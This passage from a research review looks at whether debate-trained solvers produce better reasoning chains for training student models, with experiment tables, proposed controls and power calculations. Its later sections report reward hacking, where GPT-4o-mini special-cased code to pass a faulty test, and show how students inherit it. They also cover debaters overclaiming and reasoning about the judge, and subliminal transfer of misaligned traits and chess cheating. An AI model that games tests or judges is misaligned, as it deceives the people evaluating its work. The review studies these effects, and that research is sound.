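With the smaller learner, the mixture also scored highest on all three tasks, followed by supportive remarks. Averaged over both learners, the mixture beat supportive remarks by 1.4 points. Adversarial remarks alone were no better than no discussion. They therefore seem to help only when the learner also gets corrections, perhaps because a weak model can't work out how to fix a wrong answer from an objection alone.

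These differences are small. On about 1,000 GSM8K problems, a score near 18% has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a lead of less than two points could easily be due to chance. The consistent order across tasks is more persuasive than any single result. For CommonsenseQA, Loem and colleagues had no official test answers and used GPT-4's answers instead.

Many of the challenges were also mild. In one printed problem, Pop, Crackle and Snap spend 150 dollars on cereal, with Crackle spending three times as much as Pop and Snap twice as much as Crackle. The learner correctly solved x + 3x + 6x = 150 and found that Pop spent 15 dollars. The partner suggested checking that the amounts add up to 150. Five university students who read a sample of remarks correctly identified 88% of the adversarial ones.

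After each round, the learner trained to reproduce the dataset's reference answer, with the discussion so far in its prompt. The opponent therefore changed the learner's prompts but not the text it learned to write. This training may have taught the learner to stand by a correct solution under pressure, but the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning chains that survived a challenge are better to imitate.

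### Labels from a weaker model

Debate can also improve supervision that contains no reasoning at all. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak model labels training data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who will have to supervise models more capable than themselves. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds a debate to help the weak model:

1. Two copies of Qwen-14B debate whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. The set-up assigns them opposite sides at random.
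2. Four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B learn to classify answers as correct or incorrect. Each reads the question together with the transcript of a different debate on it, and trains on the true labels.
3. These four models label new questions, and the average of their predictions becomes the label.
4. A fresh copy of Qwen-14B trains on the averaged labels.

The debaters were only prompted and started from the same pretrained model as the student, so the debate could bring out knowledge that the student already had. The student was the base model Qwen-14B with an added classification layer, so it outputs a probability and doesn't write a reasoning chain.

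The usual measure for this kind of experiment is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of a strong model that trained on the true labels. On the science questions of SciQ, the ordinary weak model scored 90.0%, the ceiling was 93.4% and the student of the debate-assisted models scored 92.6%. It recovered 2.6 / 3.4, or 76%, of the gap. A student that trained on ordinary weak labels scored 91.5% and recovered 44%. The full accuracies were:

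| Supervision | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak labels | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Weak model read a consultant's argument | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 49.3% |
| One weak model read a debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Four weak models read the same debate | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Four weak models read different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
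| True labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

The last column, Anthropic HH, is not good evidence either way, because even the student with true labels did hardly better than chance at predicting which of two responses people preferred. The 70% of the gap recovered there is 1.4 points out of 2.0, all within a point or so of chance.

On the other tasks, one debate per question raised the student's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Most of the benefit came from averaging over weak models that had read different debates. It isn't clear whether the consultancy condition also averaged over four models. If it did, debate had a real advantage of 0.5 to 1.1 points on these three tasks. If it used only one, the fair comparison is with a single weak model that read a debate, which reduces the advantage to 0.1 to 0.4 points. The paper also acknowledges that consultancy was easy to beat, because the consultant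 argued for the wrong side half the time.

### How labels differ from chains

A label gives the student one number per question. If q is the labelled probability that an answer is correct and p is the student's own probability, the loss is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

When four weak models give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the label is 0.7, and the loss is lowest when the student also predicts 0.7. The student has to learn on its own what makes answers right or wrong. A chain, by contrast, also specifies a method, an order of steps and a style.

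The two kinds of supervision therefore fail differently. If a weak model mislabels 10% of the questions at random, no simple rule fits the mistakes, and a strong student mostly learns the pattern in the other 90%. This helps explain why students trained on ordinary weak labels outperformed the weak model that labelled their data on all four tasks. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the student can learn to repeat them. A faulty chain gives the student a specific wrong argument to imitate, whatever it already knows about the subject.

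A student trained on labels also picks up less of a debater's style. A debater's bluff harms that student only if it changes the label, while a student trained on chains may learn to bluff. But a student that doesn't yet have a method learns little from labels. In the multiplication task of Bou and colleagues, a model trained on answers alone got almost nothing right. Better labels from debate are therefore encouraging for tasks the student already partly understands, such as judging answers to science questions. For tasks that need long written reasoning, the student probably has to learn from chains or develop its own through RL.

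### What students learn from reinforcement-learned chains

Research outside debate shows how much a student can gain from a trained solver's chains. After training *DeepSeek-R1* by RL, DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned smaller models on its outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen2.5 students were trained on about 800,000 samples, nearly a hundred times the number of debate chains that Adhikari and Lapata collected.

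DeepSeek-AI also ran RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter model and compared it with a distilled model of the same size. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the distilled model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks and the RL-only model averaged 58.45. This 13.1-point difference is a strong argument for learning from a better solver's chains, at least when that solver exists.

The advantage isn't always so large. *Scale or Reason?* cites a similar comparison by Mistral, with a 24-billion-parameter student. Distillation reached 60.71 and RL alone 58.91, a difference of only 1.8 points. This suggests that a developer shouldn't expect DeepSeek's margin from every trained solver. DeepSeek and Mistral used different teachers and training methods, so the comparison can't show why their results differ.

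DeepSeek-R1 was trained without an opponent, and students fine-tuned on its chains still improved. If a student improves as much on chains from an adversarially trained solver, the gain may come from the solver's RL and not from the opponent. A student fine-tuned on chains from a solver with the same amount of ordinary RL would be a much tougher baseline than the student's score before training.

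### Self-play and imitation in games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained a model against an opponent and compared the result with SFT, but they used games instead of debates. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game, so its opponent improved as it did. The model wrote its reasoning before each move, and its only reward came from winning or losing.

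The two sides of a game can have unequal chances, so the method keeps a running average of the reward, b, for each game and role. A result R then counts as

A = R − b

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a score of 0.4 and the second −0.4. Subtracting each player's average makes a win, worth 1, count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this adjustment, the model began writing empty reasoning chains after about 200 training steps.

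Liu and colleagues then tested the model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involved the games. The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a genuine base model. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 25,000 game records generated by the larger Qwen3-32B:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Kuhn poker only | All three games |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert game records | 37.4 | 39.7 |
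| Self-play | 43.4 | 44.5 |

The untrained model averaged 34.0. Training on all three games raised that average by 5.7 points through imitation of a stronger player and by 10.5 through self-play, so imitation achieved a little over half of the gain. Training against fixed opponents worked less well than self-play. This agrees with the DeepMind researchers' unpublished finding that a critic has to train alongside the solver, though a poker opponent and a mathematical critic have little in common.

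Part of both gains may come from learning a consistent answer format, as with other base models. Two other base models gained 8.0 and 10.1 points from self-play, whereas the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2.0. Format learning is less likely to explain the self-play model's 4.8-point lead over the imitator, since both had the chance to learn a format.

The comparison doesn't show that chains from adversarial training are poor teaching material, because the imitator learned from Qwen3-32B, which had not gone through this self-play. No student was trained on the self-play model's own chains. If such a student matched the self-play model, that would mean the skill can be taught through text, while a large shortfall would mean the benefit depends on practising against an opponent.

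### The studies side by side

The gains in the table below aren't comparable from row to row, because the studies used different tests and baselines. Most of the gains are averages over several tasks. In studies that have a control without an opponent, the advantage over that control is often a small part of the headline gain. In *Parameters vs. Context*, the critic is stronger than the student, so even the small advantage from the debates may come more from the critic's knowledge than from the exchange of arguments. In the table, "prompted opponent" also covers partners in cooperative discussions.

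| Study | Source of chains or labels | Opponent | Student | Baseline | Gain, in points | Control without an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and Lapata | Judge's verdicts after debates | Prompted | Two instruction-tuned vision-language models | Before training | 6.8 and 4.3 | Consultancy; debate led by 8.7 and 2.5 |
| Subramaniam and colleagues | Debaters' responses that matched the majority | Prompted | Four instruction-tuned models, answering alone | Before training | 2.3 on MATH | Voting and cooperation, tested only in groups |
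| Loem and colleagues | Reference answers, after discussion | Prompted | Two instruction-tuned Flan-T5 models | SFT without discussion | 2.8 | Supportive remarks; the mixture led by 1.4 |
| *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Labels from weak models that read debates | Prompted | Qwen-14B, a base model | Ordinary weak labels | 0.8 | Consultancy; debate led by about 0.9 |
| Debate, Train, Evolve | Answers the debaters agreed on | Prompted | Six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Before training | 8.9 on GSM-Plus | None |
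| MAGDi | Discussions among three chat models | Prompted | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Before training | 10.7 | Chains from before the discussion; the full method led by 3.1 |
| Fold-Attempt-Revisit | Discussions among three chat models, and the student's own lessons | Prompted | Two chat models | SFT on all correct solutions | 5.6 and 3.6 | None identified |
| Luo and colleagues, reasoning SFT | Debates among five copies of a teacher | Prompted | Five models, mostly instruction-tuned | Before training | −2.9 to 12.1 on GSM8K | None identified |
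| MAD-OPD | Two teachers' token probabilities after a debate | Prompted | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 model | Before training | 7.0 on tool use, 6.6 on programming | Same teachers without debate; debate alone changed scores by −0.2 and 4.6 |
| *Parameters vs. Context* | Answers from debates with a stronger critic | Prompted | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary SFT | 16.8 | Student's own answers; debate led by 2.8 |
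| *DeepSeek-R1* | Chains from a solver trained by RL | None | Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters | RL on a model of the same size | 13.1 | The whole study is opponent-free |
| Liu and colleagues, SFT on games | Game records from Qwen3-32B | Prompted | Qwen3-4B-Base | Before training | 5.7 | None |
| Liu and colleagues, self-play | The model's own games, through RL instead of SFT | Trained | Qwen3-4B-Base | Before training | 10.5 | None; SFT on game records scored 4.8 lower |

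## Testing whether the opponent made the difference

A student's gain from debate chains can have causes other than the criticism. An experiment has to rule out each of these before crediting the opponent:

| Other explanation for the gain | Control that removes it |
|---|---|
| A stronger teacher wrote the chains | Train all the solvers from one starting model, some without an opponent |
| The student saw more text | Match the number of chains and tokens |
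| More of the chains had correct answers | Apply the same answer check to every set |
| The student learned to write longer answers | Match the lengths of the chains, and measure the student's own answers |
| The student only learned the answer format | Train another student on bare answers in that format |
| The chains' style was already familiar to the student | Have one model paraphrase every set |
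| The student practised on the subject of the test | Use the same questions for every set, and add a test on another subject |

Training on answers alone can be a demanding control. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to analyse arguments. Its accuracy at detecting evidence rose from 12.5% to 95.0% with reasoning chains and to 97.5% without them. The chains did help with detecting claims, where accuracy rose from 6.5% to 93.5% with them but only to 48.25% without them.

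Style alone can produce gains as large as those reported for debate. In *Shape of Thought*, the base model Gemma-2-9B solved 30% of competition problems after training on solutions written by people, and 37% after training on paraphrases of the same solutions by a larger Gemma model, which was told not to add details. If a model rewrites debates into clean derivations, the same model should therefore rewrite the chains in the comparison set.

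Length is harder to control, because a longer version of a chain must keep the same facts, operations and intermediate values, or the comparison also tests content (*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, 2026). That study used chains as examples in prompts, not as training data. Wordier versions typically changed accuracy by 1 to 4 points, and many of the confidence intervals included zero.

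Even filtering for correct answers can change a training set in several ways. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared students trained on 1,000 chains with students trained on the 421 correct ones. The filter had mostly removed long chains on difficult problems, so the two sets also differed in size, chain length and problem difficulty.

The solvers also need a control, because RL can improve some models even when the reward is uninformative. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) includes a solver trained on random rewards, which did no better than an untrained model. Rewards from a judge raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 4.65 points.

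### What happens when researchers damage the chains

A critic is supposed to improve chains by exposing faulty steps. Researchers can test whether faulty steps matter by deliberately damaging good chains and training student models on them, which doesn't require running a debate.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did this with 4,618 correct chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which they call a base model although it was already instruction-tuned. The table shows its average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems:

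| Training chains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Same number of chains, all with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

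Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a chain matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The first claim is well supported. After training on shuffled steps, the student began over 92% of its answers with words like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. A program that assembles one chain from several debaters' steps risks doing similar damage.

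The conclusion about content is too strong. Unaltered chains raised accuracy by 9.6 points. Wrong answers removed a third of that gain, and random digits removed 45% of it. The measurements are also noisy. About 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost with wrong answers come from three questions on a 30-question competition, and removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences did slightly more harm than removing all of them.

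In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and paired each problem with a chain from another problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training chain recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and ended with a path. On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on correct chains found a path 79.9% of the time, and the one trained on swapped chains found one 83.3% of the time. A model trained on paths alone managed only 10.0%, so in this experiment training on chains helped a great deal even when they described the wrong maze.

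A follow-up from September 2026 gives a different picture. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder ones. Two of the researchers had also worked on the maze study. Accuracy was as follows:

| Training chains | Up to 15 operations | 23 operations |
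|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| First tenth of the sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| First three tenths scrambled | 98.6% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 17.4% |
| None, answers only | 87.6% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. The swapped chains were therefore worse than no chains on familiar problems and useless on the hardest ones. The models trained on them did well overall only because they could solve short problems without a relevant chain. Light scrambling did no measurable harm, although the model trained on lightly scrambled chains wrote no valid chains.

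The result most relevant to fine-tuning a base model is in an appendix to the maze study. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 mazes and tested it on several kinds:

| Training chains | Same kind of maze | Long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They consider these results largely consistent with those of the small models. But swapped chains were worse than no chains on all three kinds of maze, while correct chains added 21 points on mazes with long corridors. The content of the chains clearly mattered for a pretrained student, though it didn't always help.

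Random digits and swapped chains are also unlike the mistakes a solver makes. *Shape of Thought* includes a more realistic test, using thoroughly flawed chains that a model filled with invented formulas and false lemmas. The base model Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of competition problems before training. It solved 23% after training on chains with correct answers, 19% after ordinary chains with wrong answers, and 8% after the thoroughly flawed chains. When a quarter of the chains were thoroughly flawed and the rest had correct answers, it solved 18%. On number puzzles where one wrong operation makes the answer wrong, three base models scored 34% to 38% after training on correct chains and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones.

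Damaged chains can still help, possibly because a model uses its chain for storage. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the text carries the state of a computation from one token to the next, whatever it means to a reader. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chains had little effect on accuracy. Storage would explain why shuffling steps or replacing every digit is so harmful, but it less easily explains why a student could learn from chains in which 70% of the digits were random.

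Soundness isn't enough to make a chain useful either. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared small pretrained models that learned question answering from different kinds of chain. Verifiably correct, program-generated chains led to the lowest accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1's chains usually led to the highest. The two kinds also differed in style, so the result doesn't mean correctness is harmful.

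### What equal gains would mean

If a student learned as much from debate chains with deliberately broken steps as from the originals, the critic's effect on the soundness of the steps couldn't explain the student's gain, and a developer could probably use cheaper chains. The critic might still have helped the solver reach correct answers to harder problems, which would make the training set larger or more difficult.

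Equal gains would be convincing only if the test could reveal a difference. Scrambling 30% of the sentences lowered the score by only 1.4 points on the word problems with up to 15 operations, but by 30 points on those with 23. The test should therefore include problems harder than those in training.

Signs of debate in the student's writing wouldn't settle whether the opponent made the difference. Some researchers have described reasoning models' chains as conversations among several voices and suggested that this makes the models effective. *Position* (2025) disputes this, arguing that such patterns need not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

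A lower training loss would not show whether the opponent made the difference either. In a pilot experiment in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), student models trained on verified corrections of mistakes got better at predicting corrections they hadn't seen, but they did not reliably recover from mistakes more often when solving problems.

### The missing experiment

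A direct test would train several solvers from one starting model and compare students of their chains. Five sources of chains would cover the main possibilities:

| Source of chains | How it differs from debate |
|---|---|
| Solver trained by debate | – |
| Solver trained on a judge's votes | No critic |
| Solver trained against a fixed critic | The critic doesn't learn |
| Solver trained by RLVR | An answer key replaces the judge and critic |
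| Untrained starting model | No training; a vote among its attempts selects the chains |

The fixed critic deserves a place because Kenton and colleagues gave no figures for their runs with one. The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Train the four solvers on the same problems, with the same prompt and the same number of updates to the solver's role.
2. Have each solver and the untrained model write 16 chains for each question in a new set.
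3. Discard chains with wrong answers. For the untrained model, also discard those that disagree with its most common answer.
4. For each question that still has chains from all five sources, choose one chain from each, as close in length as possible.
5. Fine-tune identical copies of a base model on the five sets with the same settings, and test them on the same new questions.

The comparison should count only updates to the solver's role, because some updates in debate training go to the critic. It should also report total compute, since debate would use more. All solvers should get the same prompt, because mentioning an opponent could by itself change how a solver writes.

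The researchers should also decide beforehand which checkpoint of each solver to use. The one with the highest validation accuracy gives the solver without a critic its best chance. The last one shows what a developer without an answer key might get, including any habits the solver has learned that fool the judge.

Matching can remove real advantages of debate. If only the debate solver can solve a certain hard question, step 4 drops that question. A critic might also make a solver explain more, and matching lengths would hide this. The researchers should therefore train a second group of students on all the correct chains from each source. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of better chains from the effect of having more chains, longer chains or chains for harder questions.

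The results could support quite different conclusions:

| Result | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Debate leads all four alternatives | Training against a critic that learns produces better chains |
| Debate and the fixed critic tie, ahead of the judge alone | A critic helps but doesn't need training |
| Debate and the judge alone tie, ahead of the untrained model | RL on the judge's votes explains the gain |
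| Debate and RLVR tie, ahead of the judge alone | The critic makes up for the lack of an answer key |
| All five tie | Correct chains from the untrained model are good enough |
| Debate leads only without matching | The critic helps the solver produce more, longer or harder chains |

If the student trained on debate chains does best, the researchers could test why by inserting one faulty step into each chain, keeping the answer, and training another student on the altered chains. If the lead disappears, it probably came from the soundness of the original steps. The inserted faults should resemble those that solvers make. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) offers a starting point: it sorted 601 wrong chains by their errors, and six types of error covered 93.5% of them.

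### How many questions the test needs

In DeepMind's experiment, adding a critic raised the solver's peak accuracy by about 2 points. Suppose the students also differ by 2 points, with accuracies of 77% and 75%. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If each student answers a separate set of questions, the number needed per student is

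n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. This gives about 7,150 questions per student.

Giving both students the same questions is far more efficient, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If d is the share of questions that only one of them gets right, the number is approximately

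n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If d is 10%, with the better student alone right on 6% of questions and the other alone right on 4%, about 2,000 questions are enough. If d is 20%, about 4,000 are needed, so a small pilot should measure d first.

Comparing debate with four alternatives creates four chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% false-positive risk among the four comparisons raises the number of questions needed from 2,000 to about 2,800. The effect on students may also be smaller than the effect on solvers. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 7,800 questions, even for a single comparison.

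Showing a tie also requires enough data. With 2,000 shared questions and d = 10%, an observed difference of zero has a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points, which rules out a 2-point lead. With only a few hundred questions, the interval would be too wide to rule that out.

Competition sets such as AIME 2024 have only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so the scores of two students who answer each question once can't differ by 2 points. At 76% accuracy, the standard error of a score is 7.8 points. If the students disagree on 10% of the questions, and the same student gets all three of those right, a result at least that lopsided would still occur by chance a quarter of the time between equally good students. Sampling many answers to each question reduces the noise in the scores but doesn't make the 30 questions more representative.

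### Training runs, contamination and saturation

These calculations account only for the choice of questions. Training also depends on a random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights or the order of the examples. When Valmeekam and colleagues retrained a maze model on the same data with a different seed, its accuracy on one kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 64.9%.

Accuracy can also vary widely within a single run. In *TraceForge* (2026), which compares reasoning chains while keeping the questions and answers fixed, one student model scored 61.6%, 33.5% and 64.6% on a programming test at three successive checkpoints. If researchers pick the best checkpoint after seeing the test scores, they can create a difference much larger than 2 points.

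Suppose runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run per method, this variation alone gives the difference between two methods a standard error of 1.4 points, so a 2-point lead would be weak evidence that one method is better. Eight runs per method and 4,000 shared questions would bring the power back to roughly 80%.

Each of the four ways of training a solver needs eight separately trained solvers, each with its own student. Training eight students on one solver's chains would only show whether that solver's chains are good, and they might be good by chance. The full experiment therefore needs 32 RL runs, which may be why nobody has published it. A smaller first version could compare only debate and the judge's votes, with the untrained model's chains as a baseline.

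Contamination is another problem. If the base model saw the test questions during pretraining, all the students may remember some answers, which would shrink the differences between them. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-8B-Base was already trained on maze problems and only needed to learn the answer format. Questions written after the model's training data was collected would avoid this, but writing thousands of them would be expensive. Generated problems are easier to supply. The generator for Puduppully and colleagues' word problems can produce more than 90 trillion solution templates, and a program can check every step of a student's chain. But success on such artificial problems may not carry over to ordinary mathematics.

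The test also has to leave room for improvement. In *Shape of Thought*, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of competition problems and 69% of grade-school problems, and fine-tuning barely helped. On the number puzzles, where it started at 0%, both correct and wrong chains produced clear gains. A pilot with the base model and one fine-tuned student could identify difficulty levels where scores are not close to 0% or 100%. The final test should exclude the pilot questions.

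## What else the student learns from the chains

A student that gives more correct answers may also have picked up habits that an accuracy test doesn't measure. When it trains on a chain that ends in the right answer, it also learns the chain's tone, shortcuts and any remarks meant for a judge. This is a particular concern with chains from adversarial training, which rewarded the solver for winning.

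Researchers have seen some of these habits in trained debaters. Nobody seems to have tested whether a student catches them from such a solver's chains, so the nearest evidence comes from students of other teachers:

| Habit | In trained debaters | In students |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | Seen in solvers trained without a critic | Only feared |
| Emphatic style | Seen in critics and in solvers' rebuttals | Only feared |
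| Defensive padding | Not reported in solvers | Students of ordinary reasoning models copy needlessly long chains |
| Reasoning about the judge | Seen in solvers trained without a critic | Seen in a related form, with test cases in place of a judge |
| Skipping steps | Seen in solvers with and without a critic | Only feared |

The first entry refers to the authoritative language that Kenton and colleagues found in wrong solutions with high rewards. They also report that one of the trained critic's two main strategies was to point out steps the solver really had skipped, which is almost the opposite of the padding one might expect from a solver trained against a critic. The worry about padding comes from ordinary distillation, which can lead students to reproduce long and unnecessary reasoning, according to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*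 (2026).

### Correct code, suspicious reasoning

A small coding experiment from 2025 gives the clearest example of a bad habit that passed a filter for correct answers. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a forum post, GPT-4o-mini had to write short functions and could see the test cases for each one. One test case was always wrong. To pass them all, the model had to special-case its code, which means recognising the faulty test's input and returning the wrong output it expects. The researchers counted this as a hack. They proceeded as follows:

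1. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning and code under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the examples without the system prompt. For comparison, they also trained it with the prompt left in.
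4. They tested both versions on new problems of the same kind.

The version trained without the prompt hacked more than the original model, even though every training example ended in honest code. The version trained with the prompt hacked less.

The likely cause is the reasoning before the code. Half of the chains mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, and a faulty test expected 10 when the largest was 30. The model concluded in its reasoning that the function should return the first number in such cases, but then wrote code that returned the largest. A filter that checks only the code keeps this example, so the student is trained on an argument for hacking.

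Converting a solver's chains into training records changes the prompt in the same way. The solver's instructions mention an opponent and a judge, but the student's prompt contains only the problem. Thoughts about the judge that made sense under the solver's prompt then become part of how the student normally approaches a problem.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. The effect of a suspicious chain therefore seems to depend on the student's existing habits, because the reasoning is new to a student that rarely considers hacking, while the honest ending is new to one that hacks all the time. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

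Commenters suspected that the filter had missed some hacks. The post's author replied that she had checked the examples by hand and removed two or three that the automatic judge had missed, and that a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge, showed the same effect. Another commenter thought the filter might have removed the problems where hacking comes naturally, leaving chains that discuss hacking only where it makes little sense. Sampling ten attempts per problem reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. A third objected to the post's claim that training on honest examples without the prompt caused nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt. The comparison isn't fair, because the model trained on hacks had learned to hack when told to.

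The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control student trained on the code without the reasoning, so the role of the reasoning is plausible but only inferred. The effect also comes from only one kind of task, and the researchers say it is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

### Subliminal learning

Deleting every chain that mentions a judge may still not be enough, because a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers prompt a teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats as its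 favourite animal more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues also trained students on reasoning chains from a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful or dishonest answers. They filtered the training data to remove signs of this trait, but the students still inherited it, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026).

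The effect mostly requires teacher and student to come from the same initial model. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. The reason is easiest to see when the two models differ only slightly. Let δ be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ. A step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and δ is

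δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any text therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. If the two models started from unrelated weights, the outputs no longer differ by Jδ and the argument fails.

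This is awkward for anyone who fine-tunes the solver's base model. That model is the obvious student because it makes the fairest comparison with the solver, but it also meets the condition for subliminal learning. The two models don't have to be identical. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that traits still left recognisable traces between two OLMo models with different later training. But the theorem covers one small step, and a solver after long RL is further than that from the base model. The theorem also doesn't predict which traits will show up in the student's behaviour.

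Askin and colleagues measured the effect with teachers they had fine-tuned to give harmful answers about medicine or sport. The students started from the same Llama model as the teachers:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training | 6.7% |
| After SFT on the teachers' answers to mathematics problems | 25.6% |
| After SFT on the teachers' answers to varied harmless prompts | 57.6% |
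| Teachers | 83.3% |

Mathematical text transmitted much less of the trait than varied text, which is mildly reassuring for a collection of mathematical chains. Some of the rise to 25.6% may come from fine-tuning on mathematics itself, because the comparison model had no such training. The trait can still transfer when the student isn't trained on the solver's text. On-policy distillation, which uses the student's own text, gave 24.5% with mathematics and 67.2% with varied prompts.

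Dubiński and colleagues showed that a student can also learn a teacher's skills from unrelated text. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer ordinary instructions. SFT on these answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. In another test, a teacher that cheated at chess wrote number sequences, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. That student learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which contain more information than text. Students could partly learn to predict the outputs of a random neural network from a teacher's probabilities, but not from its text.

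Nief and colleagues argue that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when the size of this addition, its rank, was medium, and it vanished when the researchers updated all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

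Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. Askin and Dubiński each trained their student models with LoRA too, so their results don't contradict the objection. Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT models are harder to classify because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. On this evidence, a developer who updates all of a base model's weights with plain SFT should worry more about habits that are visible in the chains than about hidden ones, while one who uses LoRA or distils token probabilities should worry about both.

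### Starting afresh

The argument for training a new student was that it hasn't been through the game. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning trains a model to stop using an unwanted ability, but usually this only suppresses the ability, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. They asked whether a new model trained to imitate the unlearned one would also have the suppressed ability.

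In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They trained a second, randomly initialised model to match the suppressed model's token probabilities, then fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps. The suppressed model quickly recovered its Korean, but the second model learned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They got similar results with arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division.

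The student's starting weights determined how quickly it relearned Korean. Lee and colleagues also trained the original bilingual model to match an English-only model. The two models' outputs became nearly indistinguishable, but the bilingual one still relearned Korean quickly.

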